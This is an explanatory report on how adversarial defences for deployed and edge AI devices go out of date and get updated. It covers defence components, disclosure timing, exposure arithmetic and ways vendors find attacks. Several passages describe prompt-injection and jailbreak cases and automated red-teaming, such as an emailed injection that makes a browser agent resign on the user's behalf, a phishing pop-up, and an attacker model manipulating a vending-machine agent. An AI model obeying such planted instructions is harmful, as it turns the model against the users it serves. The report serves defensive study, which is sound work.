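# Keeping Adversarial Defences Up to Date on Deployed and Edge Devices

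## What a deployed defence consists of and why it goes out of date

An adversarial attack is an input designed to make a machine-learning system fail. Researchers have studied such attacks for more than a decade, first on image classifiers and later on language models, and have proposed many defences. Developers design a defence against the attacks they know about. When a new attack appears, every device that runs the defence is vulnerable to it until an update arrives. A device's exposure window is the time from the first use or publication of an attack until the device is protected against it.

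### Three kinds of attack

An adversarial image is a picture altered to make a model misread it. For example, a seller could change the pixels of a watch photograph too slightly for shoppers to notice, but enough to make an AI shopping assistant recommend his watch over two others. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) carried out this attack and several others on commercial models that read pictures. Using a technique from 2016, they made hundreds of attempts to get six such models to misidentify a person or accept sexual imagery, and succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time. Training a model to refuse bad requests does not help, because the error is in how it reads the picture.

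A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce what its safeguards should block. For example, a user who is refused bomb-making instructions might ask for them again as part of a short story. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many current models resist most of the well-known ways to disguise a request, but people keep finding new ones.

In a prompt injection, an attacker harms the user by hiding instructions in content that the model reads while it works on the user's task. For example, a user asks a browser assistant to find the cheapest television. The shop's page shows a pop-up claiming that the session has expired, and the assistant clicks the button and types a password into the attacker's page. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built 360 test pages with similar attacks for *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*.

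### The parts of a defence

A deployed defence is usually several things at once. Its defence configuration is everything in it that an update can change.

| Part | What it is | What changing it does |
|---|---|---|
| Protected model's weights | The learned numbers that determine the model's answers | Alters behaviour on every input, ordinary ones included; requires retraining and usually the largest download |
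| Guard classifier | A separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it scores as attacks | Adds protection against a new kind of attack while the protected model stays as it was |
| Threshold | The score above which the guard blocks | A lower threshold stops more attacks and more innocent requests |
| Rules | Fixed conditions in ordinary program code | Stops exactly what the rule describes; a reworded attack may pass |
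| Stored examples | Saved attacks or sample responses, or compact summaries of them, for comparison or for the model to imitate | Can cover close variants of an attack without retraining; takes up memory |
| Protective prompt | Standing instructions on how the language model should treat untrusted text | Changes the model's handling of such text in a few lines, which an attacker may manage to override |
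| Input preprocessing | A cleaning step, such as smoothing an image or stripping markup from text | Removes some attacks before the model sees them; may also remove useful detail |

The parts around the protected model are lightweight and don't require retraining it, which is why *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) calls them attractive for systems already in use. But the protection they give can be partial. In the experiments of *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), language models read security logs in which an attacker had planted instructions. With a plain prompt, the planted instructions worked 26.6% of the time on average. A more structured prompt reduced this to 17.3%, cleaning the input to 13.2%, and constraining the form of the answer to 11.8%. Most of the reduction came from the structured prompt. For images, *Evasion Attacks* (2026) likewise treats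 simple preprocessing as a partial mitigation.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an attacking program that revised its attempts after seeing the responses. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The best defence was a rule-based filter in application code, which checked each reply before the user saw it and let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. It presumably helped that the secrets were known in advance, but nobody can write a rule for every harmful answer to every question.

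The threshold is the quickest part to change because it is a single number, but it is easy to overestimate how much changing it helps. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that many successful injections contain nothing obviously harmful. A guard strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of harmless text.

### Trained once, or maintained

Most published defences are what Zhou and Hua (2024), in *Defense without Forgetting*, call one-shot. The builders train the model against attacks once and don't update it afterwards, which implicitly assumes that the attacks won't change.

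*Continual Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) describes the alternative for image classifiers. The system gathers correctly labelled attack images from web crawlers, security staff and users. Once it has enough, it adapts and starts collecting again. It is designed to adapt from few examples because the examples accumulate as attacks succeed, so waiting for a larger sample means more victims. A model retrained on a new attack can also lose its protection against old ones, which continual robust training methods try to prevent.

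Developers of language models already work this way. They need specific examples of failures before they can train against them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the result as a cat-and-mouse game in which developers patch failures and attackers look for new ones.

### Why protection against one attack does not cover the next

The standard way to harden a model is adversarial training, in which developers construct attacks and train the model to handle them correctly. With images, they must first decide what changes the attacker may make, such as tiny changes to every pixel or large changes to only a few.

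*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that robustness to one type of perturbation can conflict with robustness to another. In its toy problem, a classifier predicts a label $y$, either +1 or −1, from one strong feature and $d$ weak features. The strong feature equals $y$ with some fixed probability of at least one half. Each weak feature is random noise with a small mean $y\eta$, where $\eta$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$.

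- A classifier that looks only at the strong feature withstands tiny changes to everything, because they cannot flip a value of size 1. An attacker with a total budget of 2 can spend all of it on that feature and reverse the answer.
- A classifier that adds up the weak features barely notices a total change of 2, since the sum is large when $d$ is large. Shifting every weak feature by just $2\eta$, however, moves their average from $+\eta$ to $-\eta$, and the answer flips.

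Tramèr and Boneh showed that every classifier for this task has an error rate of at least 1/2 when averaged over the two attacks, so none does better than always answering +1.

Photographs are much messier than this, and the paper does not claim that the theorem carries over in full. The effect was milder in neural networks trained on real images against several attacks at once, which usually had 5–10% additional error compared with models trained against each attack separately. The result was worse on a set of handwritten digits, where a model trained against three kinds of change reached only about 50% union accuracy (the share of inputs it still classified correctly under the worst of the three).

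*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) found that training against one type of distortion sometimes made a model weaker against another. Even a larger distortion of the same type can fool an adversarially trained model, according to the survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021). A vendor who has just trained a model against a current attack therefore has little reason to expect it to withstand new ones.

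### The record of broken defences

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts over thirty peer-reviewed image defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Carlini and Wagner broke ten defences in 2017, Athalye and colleagues eight in 2018, Tramèr and colleagues thirteen in 2020, and Croce and colleagues nine in 2022, by which time breaking just one no longer counted as a research contribution.

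Some of these defences had looked strong because of a flaw in the testing. An attacker usually finds an adversarial image by following the model's gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the error fastest. Certain defences hide the gradient without removing the weakness, an effect called gradient masking. The usual attack then fails and the published score looks excellent, but an attack that needs no gradient succeeds. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts that the scores of many models that had seemed reliable dropped significantly when Croce and Hein introduced a stricter standard set of attacks. Testing remains uneven. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues complained of mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets.

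The same thing then happened in language-model research. Many developers tested their defences on fixed lists of known malicious prompts. Nasr and colleagues took twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and attacked each with methods tuned to it. Attack success rose from as low as 1% on the fixed list to above 95% against two protective-prompt schemes, and from 2% to 96% against a model trained to resist injections. Three of four guard classifiers failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. They also ran a contest with over 500 people, who together beat every defence they faced.

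Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave these attackers large computing budgets. Their experiment shows that the defences can fail, but it is much weaker evidence of the resources needed to make them fail. They acknowledge that guard classifiers are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

Many of these defences were already weak when they were published, but nobody had tested them hard enough to find out. An update built from observed attacks can stop those attacks without fixing the underlying weakness.

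Evidence from 2026 shows how large the gap can be between a defence's performance against fixed attacks and against attackers who adapt. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a guard classifier blocked 94.53% of the original injection pages. When the attacker could revise the page over up to 64 attempts per task, attacks succeeded on 84.18% of tasks with the guard and 93.55% without it. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues gave their attacker only ten rounds of feedback and no access to the guards' weights, and attacks still succeeded about 92% of the time on average across 21 defence configurations.

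Some results are more encouraging. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports consistently low success for attacks from a program that evolves them using feedback. The test used one attack method and was run by the people who built the defence, so the result would be more convincing if outsiders using other methods had also failed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls adversarial training "a standard but flawed defense" but also reports that developers' hardening work has significantly raised the effort an attacker needs.

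*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) supports this, at least for fixed attacks. It tested 1,500 jailbreak recipes on leading hosted models in June and July 2026 and counted those that worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one dangerous field, such as chemical weapons. In a random sample of 1,000 recipes, 63 met that threshold against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. None did against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, either in that sample or among the 500 recipes chosen by an expert. The tests excluded attacks that adapt to the target, which are the ones that defeated defences elsewhere.

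The researchers reworked public jailbreaks before using them because they expected providers to have patched the exact wording of widely circulated ones. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of expert-chosen recipes that worked for biological weapons fell from ten to zero, while the numbers in the other four fields stayed comparable or rose.

### What changes on an edge device

All of those models run in data centres. When a vendor changes a guard there, every user's next request can pass through the new version. An edge device, which may be a phone, a camera or a car, runs the model itself, so the vendor loses most of that convenience.

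Edge devices have limited memory and power. A guard classifier is a second model that has to fit on the device alongside the first and run on the same battery, and content filters need extra computation even on systems that have plenty. The connection may be slow, metered or absent for long stretches. The owner may postpone an update or switch updates off, sometimes with good reason, such as a past update that broke something.

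An attacker can also buy the device. With enough skill, they may be able to extract the model's weights, which gives them white-box access, meaning they can compute the gradients directly instead of guessing from the model's answers. They can also rehearse the attack unobserved. The attacker in *BrowseSafe++* needed repeated attempts, which a hosted service might notice, but a camera disconnected from the network can't report them. The maintained defence of Wang and colleagues assumes a cloud system and an attacker who does not know how the defence works, and neither assumption is safe for a device the attacker owns.

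### The update cycle

Restoring protection after a new attack takes six steps. The fleet, in what follows, is all the devices that run one vendor's defence.

1. **Notice.** Someone recognises that a new attack exists. It may be the vendor's own monitoring team, an outside researcher or an annoyed customer.
2. **Collect.** The vendor gathers examples of the attack and works out what the system should have done with each.
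3. **Build.** Engineers change one or more parts of the defence configuration. This may be a new rule written in an afternoon, a guard classifier retrained from a handful of observed attacks (a method called Rapid Response does this), or new weights for the protected model.
4. **Test.** They check that the new configuration stops the new attack, still stops the old ones and leaves ordinary inputs alone.
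5. **Distribute.** The vendor sends the update to the fleet, with a digital signature so that devices can tell it from a forgery.
6. **Install.** Each device verifies the update and switches to it, often only after a restart or the owner's consent.

The exposure window opens when the attack is first used or published, which may be well before the vendor notices, and closes on each device when that device installs the fix. The first four steps delay the whole fleet equally, but distribution and installation take longer on some devices than on others. A phone on home Wi-Fi may have the fix while a camera from the same vendor, in a barn with a poor signal, is still running the old version.

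## How long devices stay exposed after a new attack appears

A vendor controls the part of the exposure window between learning of an attack and releasing an update. It has much less control over the time before and after, because attackers can use an attack quietly for months before the vendor hears of it, and owners can ignore an update for as long as they like.

| Part of the delay | Who controls it | What makes it long |
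|---|---|---|
| Notice | Attackers, outside researchers and the vendor's monitoring team | Attackers share the method privately; devices send nothing back |
| Build | The vendor | Engineers have too few examples, or must retrain the protected model instead of adding a rule |
| Test | The vendor | There are many device types and old attacks to recheck |
| Approve | The vendor's managers and, for some products, a regulator | The change needs a formal assessment |
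| Release | The vendor and any company whose software the update must pass through | The fix waits for the next scheduled version |
| Install | The owner, or the vendor if updates are automatic | The connection is poor, or the owner puts off the restart |

Noticing an attack can take longer than all the other steps in responding to it. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of how software flaws are found and fixed, cites an estimate that attacks on previously unknown flaws last 312 days on average before disclosure. *Do Anything Now* (2023) found that jailbreak prompts reached websites an average of 23 days after first appearing on Reddit or Discord. One family of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to websites, apparently because its users asked each other not to post it publicly, so a vendor who monitored only websites would have missed it for that long.

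### Continual adaptive robustness

Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, proposed a formal standard for a maintained defence, which they call continual adaptive robustness. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, restated it more compactly. The restated version uses these quantities:

- $K(t)$ is the set of attacks that the defender knows about at time $t$. If $T(P)$ is the time at which the defender discovers attack $P$, then $K(t)=\{P \mid T(P)\le t\}$.
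- $\mathcal{L}(h_t,t)$ is the loss of the current model $h_t$ when every input meets whichever attack in $K(t)$ hurts it most. If the loss simply counts mistakes, this is one minus the union accuracy.
- $\Delta t$ is the grace period, the time the defender has to recover from a new attack.
- $\delta_{\text{unknown}}$ is the loss the defender tolerates during a grace period, and $\delta_{\text{known}}$ is the smaller loss it tolerates the rest of the time.

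A defence meets the standard if $\mathcal{L}(h_t,t)\le\delta_{\text{unknown}}$ whenever the defender discovered some attack less than $\Delta t$ ago, and $\mathcal{L}(h_t,t)\le\delta_{\text{known}}$ at all other times.

Suppose a camera vendor chooses tolerances of 60% and 30% and a grace period of 14 days, and learns of a new attack on 1 March. Until 15 March, its model may misread up to 60% of images under the worst known attack. After that, it may misread only up to 30%. If the new attack fools the model every time, the vendor fails the standard on 1 March, before its engineers can respond. The standard therefore requires some protection against unseen attacks as well as quick repairs.

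Under the compact version, if the vendor discovers a new attack every ten days, the 30% limit never applies because there is always an attack less than 14 days old. The loss also covers all known attacks together, so protection against old attacks may weaken to the looser limit during each grace period. The 2024 paper also defines a stricter goal, adversarial resilience, which requires the error on older attacks to stay within the tighter limit even when a new attack arrives.

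For edge devices, the more serious problem is when the measured period starts and ends. It starts only when the defender discovers the attack, although the 2024 paper does keep a separate set of the attacks that the attacker knows. The defender also has only one model, $h_t$, and replaces it everywhere at once. A vendor with a fleet would have to apply the standard to each device separately, with a grace period long enough to include installation.

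Neither of the two simple strategies works well. The defender can retrain from scratch on every known attack, which requires a long grace period, or train one general defence and never update it, which takes no time but requires a very loose $\delta_{\text{known}}$. In a benchmark that the 2024 paper cites, the best general defence got 3.3% of inputs right under the worst attack.

### Adding up the exposure

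Suppose a vendor has $N$ devices and releases a fix $T$ days after someone publishes an attack. Suppose also that installation times follow an exponential distribution with mean $m$ days, so a share $e^{-s/m}$ of the fleet is still unprotected $s$ days after release. The total exposure in device-days is then

$$N\left(T+\int_0^\infty e^{-s/m}\,ds\right)=N(T+m).$$

If half of a fleet of 100,000 cameras installs the fix within 7 days, the mean installation delay is $m=7/\ln 2$, or about 10.1 days. With $T=10$ days, the total exposure is about 2.0 million device-days. Cutting $T$ to 1 day would reduce this by 0.9 million device-days, while halving the installation delay would reduce it by 0.5 million.

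Suppose that 5% of the cameras never update. Those 5,000 cameras add about 1.8 million device-days of exposure in the first year, almost as many as the other 95,000 combined. Releasing the fix sooner doesn't protect them. Getting half of them to update promptly would prevent nearly as many device-days of exposure as cutting nine days from the engineering work.

Device-days measure opportunity, not harm. A camera at the entrance to a bank counts the same as one pointed at a bird feeder.

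### From report to release

Researchers at RSAC, a security-conference organiser, reported a weakness in Apple's on-device language model on 15 October 2025. Apple released the fix 160 days later, on 24 March 2026. These dates come from RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* and Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.4 and iPadOS 26.4* (2026).

That is slow compared with ordinary software, but not extremely so. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to vendors and gives them 120 days to respond. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The Chrome browser team fixed outside reports in a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026. Most vendors therefore probably don't need the full 120 days for the engineering, and more likely schedule the work around the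 deadline.

These medians exclude reports that were never fixed. Maintainers fixed 58–94% of reports in programmes that sent them carefully selected findings, but only 5–26% in programmes that sent reports in bulk. The programmes also differed in many other ways, so bulk sending may not explain the whole gap. A vendor who receives thousands of machine-generated jailbreaks may well leave most of them unfixed too. Released fixes can also be incomplete. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the flaw. The figure for adversarial defences is probably higher, because attackers have easily adapted to them.

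Hosted language models don't need updates installed on each device, but their providers can still take months to fix a vulnerability. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a side-channel attack, in which an eavesdropper learns something from the traffic between a user and a model without sending the model anything. The case shows how differently vendors respond to the same report, although it isn't an adversarial attack in the sense used here. The researchers notified 28 providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixes in place in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some providers declined to fix it, and several had not replied by November.

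### From release to installation

A finished fix can take months to reach an Android phone. Android's core, or kernel, comes from Linux, so a Linux fix must pass into Google's shared Android branches and then into the software for each phone. *Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) traced fixes for 17 Linux flaws that attackers could exploit on Android. Vulnerable monthly Android branches that later received a fix got it a median of 21.5 days after Linux did. The fixes took a median of 181 days to reach Google's own Pixel phones, but that figure covers only eight combinations of flaw and phone and excludes nine more that were still waiting for a fix.

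A phone could get regular updates and still miss a particular fix. For one flaw, a branch with the fix was available on 1 July 2026, but the Pixel 10 was still on an older branch on 15 September, after three more software releases, so even an owner who installed every update immediately would have remained vulnerable.

Fixing a flaw in a device's chip involves another company, the chip maker. *Vulnerability, Where Art Thou?* (2024) found that fixes for flaws in Android phone chips reached users a median of 71 days after publication, and some took more than eight months. For 41% of the flaws, no phone maker listed a fix in its changelogs. Some phones may have received unlisted fixes, but their owners couldn't have known.

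Once an update is available, installing it automatically helps, though perhaps less than one would hope. Lbath and colleagues cite research on 8.4 million vulnerable computers, in which silent updates took 27 days to patch half the machines and manual updates took 41. Under the formula above, the mean delays are about 39 and 59 days. For 100,000 devices the difference is 2.0 million device-days, more than twice what the camera vendor saved by cutting its own work from ten days to one.

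Apple's figures suggest that the exponential curve is too optimistic about the slowest devices. Apple released iOS 26 on 15 September 2025, and 150 days later 66% of all iPhones were running it, according to 9to5Mac's *Are people updating to iOS 26?* (2026). An exponential curve through that point predicts 85% after 265 days, but MacRumors' *Apple Reveals How Many iPhones Were Running iOS 26 Before WWDC* (2026) reports 79%. Both figures count only devices that used the App Store on the day of the survey, so they miss unused phones and probably overstate adoption.

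iOS 26 was also a major new version, which people may avoid for reasons that have nothing to do with security, and Apple continues to patch older versions for some phones. Even so, some phones fell through the gap. In Apple's *About the security content of iOS 18.7.7 and iPadOS 18.7.7* (2026), the company says that it first shipped its fixes for a set of web attacks called DarkSword in 2025. On 1 April 2026 it offered an update of the older system to more devices, so that owners with automatic updates could get those protections without moving to iOS 26.

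Other connected devices can be much further behind. *CROSSCON* (2024), a paper on security software for such devices, cites an analysis of about 1.06 million of them whose installed firmware was 19.2 months old on average. Vendors may be responsible for some of this delay. If a company stopped issuing updates two years ago, its camera will have two-year-old firmware and remain unprotected even if the owner has installed every update.

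### How long attacks keep working

Jailbreaks seem to become less effective as new models replace old ones, but an edge device benefits only if someone installs the newer model. *JailMeter* (2026) retested 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT families and found that success generally fell on newer models, most clearly within a single family. Large models, however, could be more susceptible to elaborate prompts because they were better at following them. The study compared different models, so it doesn't show how long a given prompt keeps working against one product.

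A new version may also inherit its predecessor's weaknesses. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) tested 3,212 prompts on a set of related models. Only 151 of them (4.7%) worked at least 90% of the time on every model. But a prompt that worked reliably on one model was more likely to work on another built from the same base model (the general-purpose model that a developer trains further to make a product). A vendor who retrains from the same base should therefore retest old jailbreaks before assuming that the new version blocks them.

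People may also keep using a jailbreak after it stops being new. To simulate which prompts people used during 2023, *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) assumed that experienced users choose the prompts gaining votes fastest on a jailbreak-sharing site, while novices choose those with the most votes overall. If that is roughly right, a fix that arrives after experienced users have switched to other prompts still stops many novices.

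Prompt injections can stay on a web page until a vulnerable model reads them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) identified 9,681 pages with injections in a web crawl from October 2025. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection at that time. This figure overstates how long injections typically last, because a crawl on a single date is more likely to catch long-lived ones. Among pages still reachable in January 2026, about a third of the injections found in the HTML were gone.

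Most of the injections were weak. In page-summary tests, small models followed the injected text in 4.2% of trials and closed commercial models in 0.6%. Small models are the most likely to fit on edge devices, so old injections that no longer work on large hosted models may still work on these devices.

### Publishing an attack before the fix

A researcher who discovers an attack can report it privately to the vendor or make it public. The usual compromise in software is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the vendor first and waits a fixed period, commonly 90 days, before publishing. Apple's policy is not to discuss or confirm a security issue until it has investigated and a fix is available.

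The case for delaying publication of an attack is that publishing gives it to people who could not have found it themselves, while the vendor's customers can do little except stop using the product. Attackers can move quickly. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of software flaws that attackers have exploited. Lbath and colleagues looked at flaws listed there within 90 days of being publicly recorded, and found that the median time from record to listing was 2 to 5 days in each year from 2022 to 2026. Few vendors could get a fix onto a fleet of phones in that time.

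The case for publishing an attack early is that attackers may already have it, in which case silence mainly keeps defenders uninformed. In the terms of Dai and colleagues' 2024 paper, a published attack enters the attacker's and the defender's sets of known attacks at once, whereas one that an attacker discovers enters only the attacker's. Publication also reaches vendors the researcher didn't know to contact, and it may embarrass slow ones into acting. Shehada and Qian found that fixes for widely publicised flaws took a median of 96 days to get from Android's branches to Pixel phones, compared with 161 days for other flaws. But the comparison covers only three publicised cases and five others, and Shehada and Qian don't attribute the difference to publicity alone.

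Much of the disagreement is about how likely attackers are to know of the attack already. Suppose the vendor of the 100,000 cameras would take 90 days to release a fix after a private report but only 10 if the attack were public.

| | Private report, fix after 90 days | Immediate publication, fix after 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else knows the attack until the fix is out | 1.0 million device-days | 2.0 million device-days |
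| Attackers already have it on the day of the report | 10.0 million device-days | 2.0 million device-days |

On these numbers, immediate publication lowers expected exposure if there is more than a one-in-nine chance that attackers already have the attack. The true threshold should be higher, because device-days don't measure the number of attackers, which publication can raise from a few to thousands. The threshold also rises if publicity speeds up the vendor less than assumed here.

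Coordinated disclosure has relied on the assumption that two people rarely find the same flaw at the same time. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that others rediscover about 5.7% of privately held software flaws in a year, which would make a 90-day wait fairly safe. That estimate may no longer hold now that AI systems search for flaws. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers were trying to exploit it before the agreed embargo ended. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public. Jailbreaks are presumably even easier to rediscover, since anyone can try new wordings without reading code.

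An attack is also harder to keep secret once the vendor releases a fix, because attackers can study the fix to work out what it corrects. Lbath and colleagues cite demonstrations in which AI models wrote working attacks from public software patches within hours. A new filtering rule that anyone can read on the device would reveal at least as much as a software patch, though retrained weights are probably harder to interpret. The devices that install the fix last are therefore still exposed during the most dangerous period, even if the researcher never publishes anything.

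For edge devices, the better default is probably to report a new attack to the vendor privately, with a deadline well short of 90 days, and to publish immediately if there are signs that attackers already have the method. A short deadline keeps most of the pressure on the vendor without giving the attack to everyone on the first day, but it doesn't protect the cameras that never update.

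## Finding new attacks and collecting examples of them

Before a vendor can start on a fix, someone has to find the attack and, ideally, provide a working example. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes four ways Google collects prompt injections against the AI features in Gmail, Docs and its other office software. Google's staff attack the products by hand, run programs that attack them automatically, pay outside researchers for reports, and monitor social media, press releases and blogs for attacks published by others. Vendors can also learn about attacks from users' complaints and by checking their models' past outputs.

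### Reports from outside

Published research often exposes a weakness that several products share. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes attacks, including data theft, on browsers with a built-in AI agent that acts for the user. The affected vendors declined coordinated disclosure, so the article doesn't name their products, and customers can't tell from it whether theirs is affected.

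Outside researchers also tend to start work after launch, because they usually get a product at the same time as customers. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with an AI agent, in October 2025. Researchers then showed that a few words hidden in a Google document or a clipboard link could manipulate it (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). Researchers may never study a little-known camera.

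A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of weaknesses. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on a wide range of harmful requests. These jailbreaks take a lot of work to find. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes an earlier public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the guard classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight, and those four needed about 50 hours on average.

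A bounty mostly brings in the attacks that the vendor has decided to pay for. Anthropic's bounty targets biological threats, and someone whose jailbreak covers another subject or works on only one question has little reason to submit it. Participants also sign an agreement not to publish a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. This keeps the jailbreak from attackers, but also from other vendors whose products may have the same weakness.

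Some attackers would rather share or sell a method than report it. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. These firms can find only what people post somewhere, and they may find a method months late if attackers keep it within a private group.

User reports depend on the attack having a victim who notices it. Someone whose camera unlocks the door for a stranger will probably complain, but a shopper who buys a watch because of an altered photograph won't know anything went wrong. With a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and has no reason to report it. Complaints also come after the harm, and they usually describe what happened without including the input that caused it, so the vendor may still have no example to train on.

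### Checks after the fact

A guard classifier has to be fast because it runs while the user waits, but a check on stored conversations can use a larger model and run more slowly. Anthropic runs such checks to find jailbreaks that are in use and to estimate how often people discover new ones.

These checks can catch an attack soon after its first use and provide its full text. They miss attacks that the larger model also classifies as harmless. Nobody has a list of these attacks, so their number is hard to estimate. Anthropic gets a partial answer from its bounty programme, which it uses to test whether its monitoring detects known attackers. But bounty participants have no reason to hide, so the monitoring may do worse against criminals.

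### Searching before attackers do

If the vendor finds an attack first and fixes it on every device, there is no exposure window. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google's Chrome team automatically searches for attacks on its browser agent. Researchers write an initial set of attacks, language models generate more from them, and the system places these in malicious test sites. The team prioritises attacks that could reach many people, such as those in advertisements and social-media posts, or that could do lasting harm, such as unwanted payments. It also reruns the attacks when engineers change something, to check quickly whether the change has weakened the defence.

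OpenAI does something similar for Atlas, but trains a model specifically to attack. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a loop with four steps:

1. **Attack.** A language model writes a possible injection, such as an email with hidden instructions. OpenAI trains this attacker by reinforcement learning, which rewards it when an attack succeeds.
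2. **Simulate.** A simulator works out how the browser agent would respond to the injection, and returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the injection and tries again, several times if necessary.
3. **Retrain.** OpenAI trains a new version of the agent to ignore the injections, concentrating on those that currently work.
4. **Ship.** OpenAI sends the new version to users. It may also change the monitoring, the protective prompt or other safeguards.

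In one demonstration, the attacker put an email in a user's inbox with instructions for the agent to write a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf.

The attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it has access to the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to users. OpenAI says the attacker found strategies that had not come up in human testing or outside reports, and can steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. One new class of attacks led to a security update, which OpenAI had given to all Atlas users by 22 December 2025.

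The announcement doesn't give an attack success rate from before or after the update. Tech Digest reports that a spokesperson declined to say whether the measures had led to a measurable drop in successful injections. The loop finds attacks, but it is unclear how many of them outsiders would also have found, or how many of the outsiders' attacks it misses.

OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams. It says it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher quoted by Nolan, thinks this kind of testing catches obvious failures without changing the underlying problem. He wants much clearer limits on what these agents may do and whose instructions they follow. Both could be right, since a vendor can restrict an agent and keep looking for ways around the restrictions.

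### Results from 2026

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker model trained at the same time as a group of defending models, so that each side had to keep improving. GPT‑Red broke GPT‑5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios it had not trained on, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used it to train GPT‑5.6. An early version of GPT‑Red had discovered an attack called "Fake Chain-of-Thought", which worked more than 95% of the time on GPT‑5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT‑5.6 Sol. GPT‑Red's attacks in the category OpenAI calls direct prompt injections succeeded against the new model only 0.05% of the time.

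These are OpenAI's own measurements, and the last one is the weakest evidence because GPT‑5.6 trained on GPT‑Red's attacks and should resist them well. A different attacker might do much better, as Nasr and colleagues' attacks did against defences with near-perfect scores. OpenAI also reports that, after further training, its attackers found new threats that broke existing models.

The vending machine test is more convincing evidence that attacks developed in simulation work in practice. GPT‑Red developed its attacks against a simulated copy of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It then used them on the real agent, cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order.

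Anthropic had taken a different view eight months earlier, in November 2025, when it wrote that human testers "consistently outperform automated systems" at finding creative attacks. This may have changed as automated attackers got better. The claims are also about different things, because a program could break far more scenarios than people do and still never find the strangest attack.

Anthropic's own results have improved too. Its automated attacker succeeded 1.4% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5's browser agent with new safeguards, down from 7.6% with the old ones. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes against the later Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, which they surely weren't, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%. In a more general test by the security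 firm Gray Swan, the success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

A score of zero is good for customers, but an attacker that never succeeds provides no new examples to train on, so the vendor has to build a stronger one or go back to human testers. Human testing gets expensive at that point. Anthropic put more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts into testing a newer set of guard classifiers and found one high-risk vulnerability.

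### What an edge device can report

Automated search suits edge devices because the vendor can do it in a laboratory, without customer data. But few camera makers could afford to train a system like GPT‑Red, which took as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of its kind. A laboratory also can't reproduce every doorway or kind of bad weather, so most vendors will still want to know what happens on the devices they have sold.

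The provider of a hosted model can monitor all of its users for signs of a new attack, as Simon Willison points out on his weblog. An edge device doesn't normally send its inputs anywhere, and *TinyMLOps* (2022), a paper on running machine-learning models on small devices, gives this as one of the main reasons for having one. The device could keep a log and send that, but the log would show a missed attack as a normal image or an allowed request. It would identify the attacks that the defence blocked, which are the ones the vendor least needs to hear about.

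There are several ways to get more information, and each has a cost.

| Method | What leaves the device | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | A small share of all inputs | Rare attacks seldom end up in the sample |
| Uncertain cases only | Inputs on which the model had low confidence | Misses attacks that make the model confidently wrong |
| On-device summaries | Counts, confidence scores and running times | May reveal that something changed, but includes no example of the attack |
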